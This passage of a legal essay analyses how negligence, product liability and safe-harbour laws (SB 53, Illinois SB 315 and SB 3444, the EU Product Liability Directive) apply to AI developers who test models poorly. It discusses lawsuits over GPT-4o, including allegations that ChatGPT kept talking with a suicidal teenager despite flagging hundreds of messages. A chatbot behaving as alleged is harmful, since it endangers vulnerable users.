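| The violation caused the injury | Depends on the facts, as above | Depends on the facts |
| The statute was meant to prevent this kind of event | Probably not, because SB 53 concerns catastrophes | Probably |
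| The statute was meant to protect people like the victim | Doubtful | Probably |

SB 53 is therefore a poor basis for most injury claims. Even after a catastrophe, the family would have to show that the particular violation caused the death, which would be hard if the developer's only violation was publishing a report late. The developer could also rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

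The developer might object that only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties. That objection should not be decisive, because the family would be suing for negligence and using the statute only to prove carelessness. But no court appears to have decided this question.

New York's RAISE Act raises much the same problem because it also concerns catastrophes. New York courts can treat the violation of a state statute as negligence in itself if the statute imposes a specific duty. A duty to publish a report before release is specific, but a duty to follow a framework may not be if the framework is full of words like "appropriate".

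In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is usually only evidence of negligence. Lawmakers also amended SB 315 to state that private citizens cannot sue under it, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes the amendments more broadly, as clarifying that the bill creates no civil liability. A developer would cite the amendments against anyone using the act in an injury claim, although ordinary negligence claims remain available.

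People suing OpenAI have so far relied on older laws. A San Francisco court is handling 12 ChatGPT cases together, and the motion to combine them described eight. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight include claims of negligence per se. All four cite California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites manslaughter. Those laws fit the alleged harm much better than SB 53 does, but the claimants may struggle to show that a company acted "deliberately" through a chatbot. SB 53 could not have helped them because the events happened before it took effect.

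### Who has to prove what

A process failure can also leave a victim without the evidence she needs. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign warning that there was none. It did neither, and nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer.

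The same reasoning might apply to a developer that was supposed to monitor a dangerous test and kept no records of it. It would not help a claimant much against a developer whose only failure was an outdated framework, because the developer's test results and messages would still exist.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but a victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

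Several rules make this easier. If the victim presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume the following:

- The product was defective if the company refused to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
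- The defect caused the damage, if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- Either or both of these points, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the point is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

An out-of-date document would not usually satisfy the second ground for presuming a defect. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation current, but that rule mainly helps regulators and other businesses understand a model, and is hard to describe as a safety rule meant to prevent a patient's injury. A developer's failure to reduce a serious cybersecurity risk would be a better basis, though courts have not yet considered how the two laws interact.

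Disclosure may matter more than the presumptions. If the patient lived in Germany, she could ask for the developer's test results and any internal warnings about the update. A developer with good records could use them to defend itself, but if it had lost its records or never made any, it would have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

Under the directive, a company can also be liable for a defect that arises after release from its own update, or from its failure to provide a necessary safety update, as long as the product was still under its control. This rule suits AI models that developers run on their own servers and change every few weeks.

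But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain losses, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. The hospital could not use it to claim for its computers. The patient would also have to persuade the court that a model is defective because it gave a criminal too much help.

### Ignored warnings and punitive damages

Courts in most American states can add punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. To win them in California, a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct that shows a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

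In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Crash tests had revealed the danger, and there was evidence that managers had decided against cheap repairs.

Forgetting to update a framework is careless, but punitive damages require a conscious disregard of danger. A claimant would have a much stronger case if the safety team had told an executive that the old safeguards did not work on the new model and the executive had released it anyway. California also requires an officer, director or managing agent of the company to have taken part in the misconduct or approved it, so a warning that reached only a junior engineer might not be enough. A claimant who has suffered no harm cannot recover punitive damages instead.

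### The allegations about GPT-4o

Several lawsuits against OpenAI involve the same alleged process failure, a rushed safety test of GPT-4o, which the company released in May 2024.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman moved the model's launch forward so that it would come one day before a Google event. It also alleges that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety tests into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm.

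In its complaint, the family uses OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 to argue that the company originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on one self-harm test of that kind, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in longer conversations. If the family is right, the original test did not cover the kind of long conversation Adam had with the model. OpenAI could reply that it was not careless to lack a test it had not yet developed, but long conversations were an obvious thing to test in a chatbot.

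The Raines also cite changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. They allege that shortly before the launch OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse requests about self-harm with one to keep the conversation going, and that it relaxed the rules again two months before Adam's death. This claim differs from one about stale documentation because the family argues that OpenAI's updates to its rules made the product more dangerous. If they did, causation is easier to argue than with the rushed test, because the rules directly shaped the model's answers.

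Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the amended complaint changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The family is seeking punitive damages and alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but nothing stopped the conversations. If true, this is strong evidence of weak monitoring. It is weaker evidence of conscious disregard, because the flags were automatic and managers may not have seen them.

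Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including negligence, gross negligence, defective design, deception and public nuisance. The state repeats the allegation that testing lasted one week, and alleges that staff were dismayed to see OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated as an afterthought. It lists inadequate testing as a breach of OpenAI's duty of care, and cites Altman's alleged decision to push the launch through as evidence of gross negligence.

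Causation is a serious weakness in this part of Florida's case. The Preparedness Framework deals with catastrophic risks, so following it perfectly might not have revealed how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager. Florida names five people who used GPT-4o, but the student accused of the Florida State University shooting is not among them. The state would have to show which model he used and what a longer test of it would have changed. Florida also presents more safety testing as a safer alternative design. Because testing is not itself a design, the state would need to identify a safer version of ChatGPT that the tests would have led OpenAI to build.

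The allegation about the one-week test appears in other private suits, including the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). These suits add little support for it, because much of the published evidence comes from the same 2024 press reports and statements by former staff. OpenAI's internal records would be far better evidence, and claimants can demand them before trial.

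OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had already had suicidal thoughts for years, and that he had broken its terms of use. These points mostly concern causation and could defeat the claim even if a jury thought the testing was poor.

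Most rulings so far have been procedural. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. OpenAI argued that the mother's estate was already suing over the same events in state court, but the judge found the two cases different enough for both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o carelessly, so these claims remain allegations.

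### Should good procedure protect a developer?

Bad procedure can help a victim win, but developers can also rely on good procedure to some extent, because a careful test is evidence of reasonable care. A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company that meets set conditions from some or all liability.

Since 2018, Ohio has let a company defend itself against certain claims over a data breach by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. When the standard changes, the company has a year to update its programme, and it can lose this defence if it doesn't.

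Legislators proposed similar protection for AI in 2025. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected developers from some claims over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, developers would have had to publish documents about their models and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version. Congress has not passed the bill. In California, an early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence if a state-approved private body had certified their model, but the bill did not become law that year.

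Illinois considered a much broader shield in 2026. Under SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on the model. A careless developer could still have owed damages for harm below those thresholds.

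The bill also let developers rely on old documents in some cases. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer did not need a protocol or report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer that reasonably but wrongly expected an update to be minor could have kept its immunity without testing the update.

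OpenAI supported SB 3444, and a spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Better arguments for a safe harbour are that it would protect companies from jurors' hindsight and give them a reason to make specific promises in their frameworks.

Critics thought the Illinois bill offered AI companies far too much in return for a document. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that intention or recklessness is not the usual standard for highly dangerous activities and would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting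 AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, 2026, *It's just a bill*). That figure is only a rough guide, because his group opposed the bill and the wording of such a question can affect the answer.

The critics have the stronger argument about this bill. It did not require the protocol to be adequate, and it would have removed liability for the largest harms, where the threat of damages is already weak because a developer may be unable to pay.

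By May, OpenAI had changed its position. Capitol Fax reported that the company told the Illinois Senate it did not support the safe harbour and that some people had mistaken its silence on that provision for an endorsement. SB 3444 was still in committee in April, and the legislature instead passed SB 315, which contains no such safe harbour. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and the governor signed it in July (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

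Several federal proposals in 2026 would increase developers' liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would let people sue developers for negligence and under strict liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies, along with a provision overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House Democrat's October draft would make it easier for injured people to sue (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

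A federal law could still protect developers indirectly. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a House discussion draft from June would override state laws on how companies build models but leave general consumer protection statutes in place. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Developers might argue that a negligence claim over testing before release is also a state rule about how to build a model. Congress could prevent that argument by stating that injured people keep their existing claims.

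A narrower safe harbour would be easier to defend. If an independent auditor confirmed that a developer had followed a specific, up-to-date framework, the developer could be exempt from punitive damages but would still have to compensate anyone it carelessly injured. Following such a framework is good evidence that the developer did not consciously disregard the risk, but much weaker evidence that it took enough care, because the framework itself may have been inadequate.
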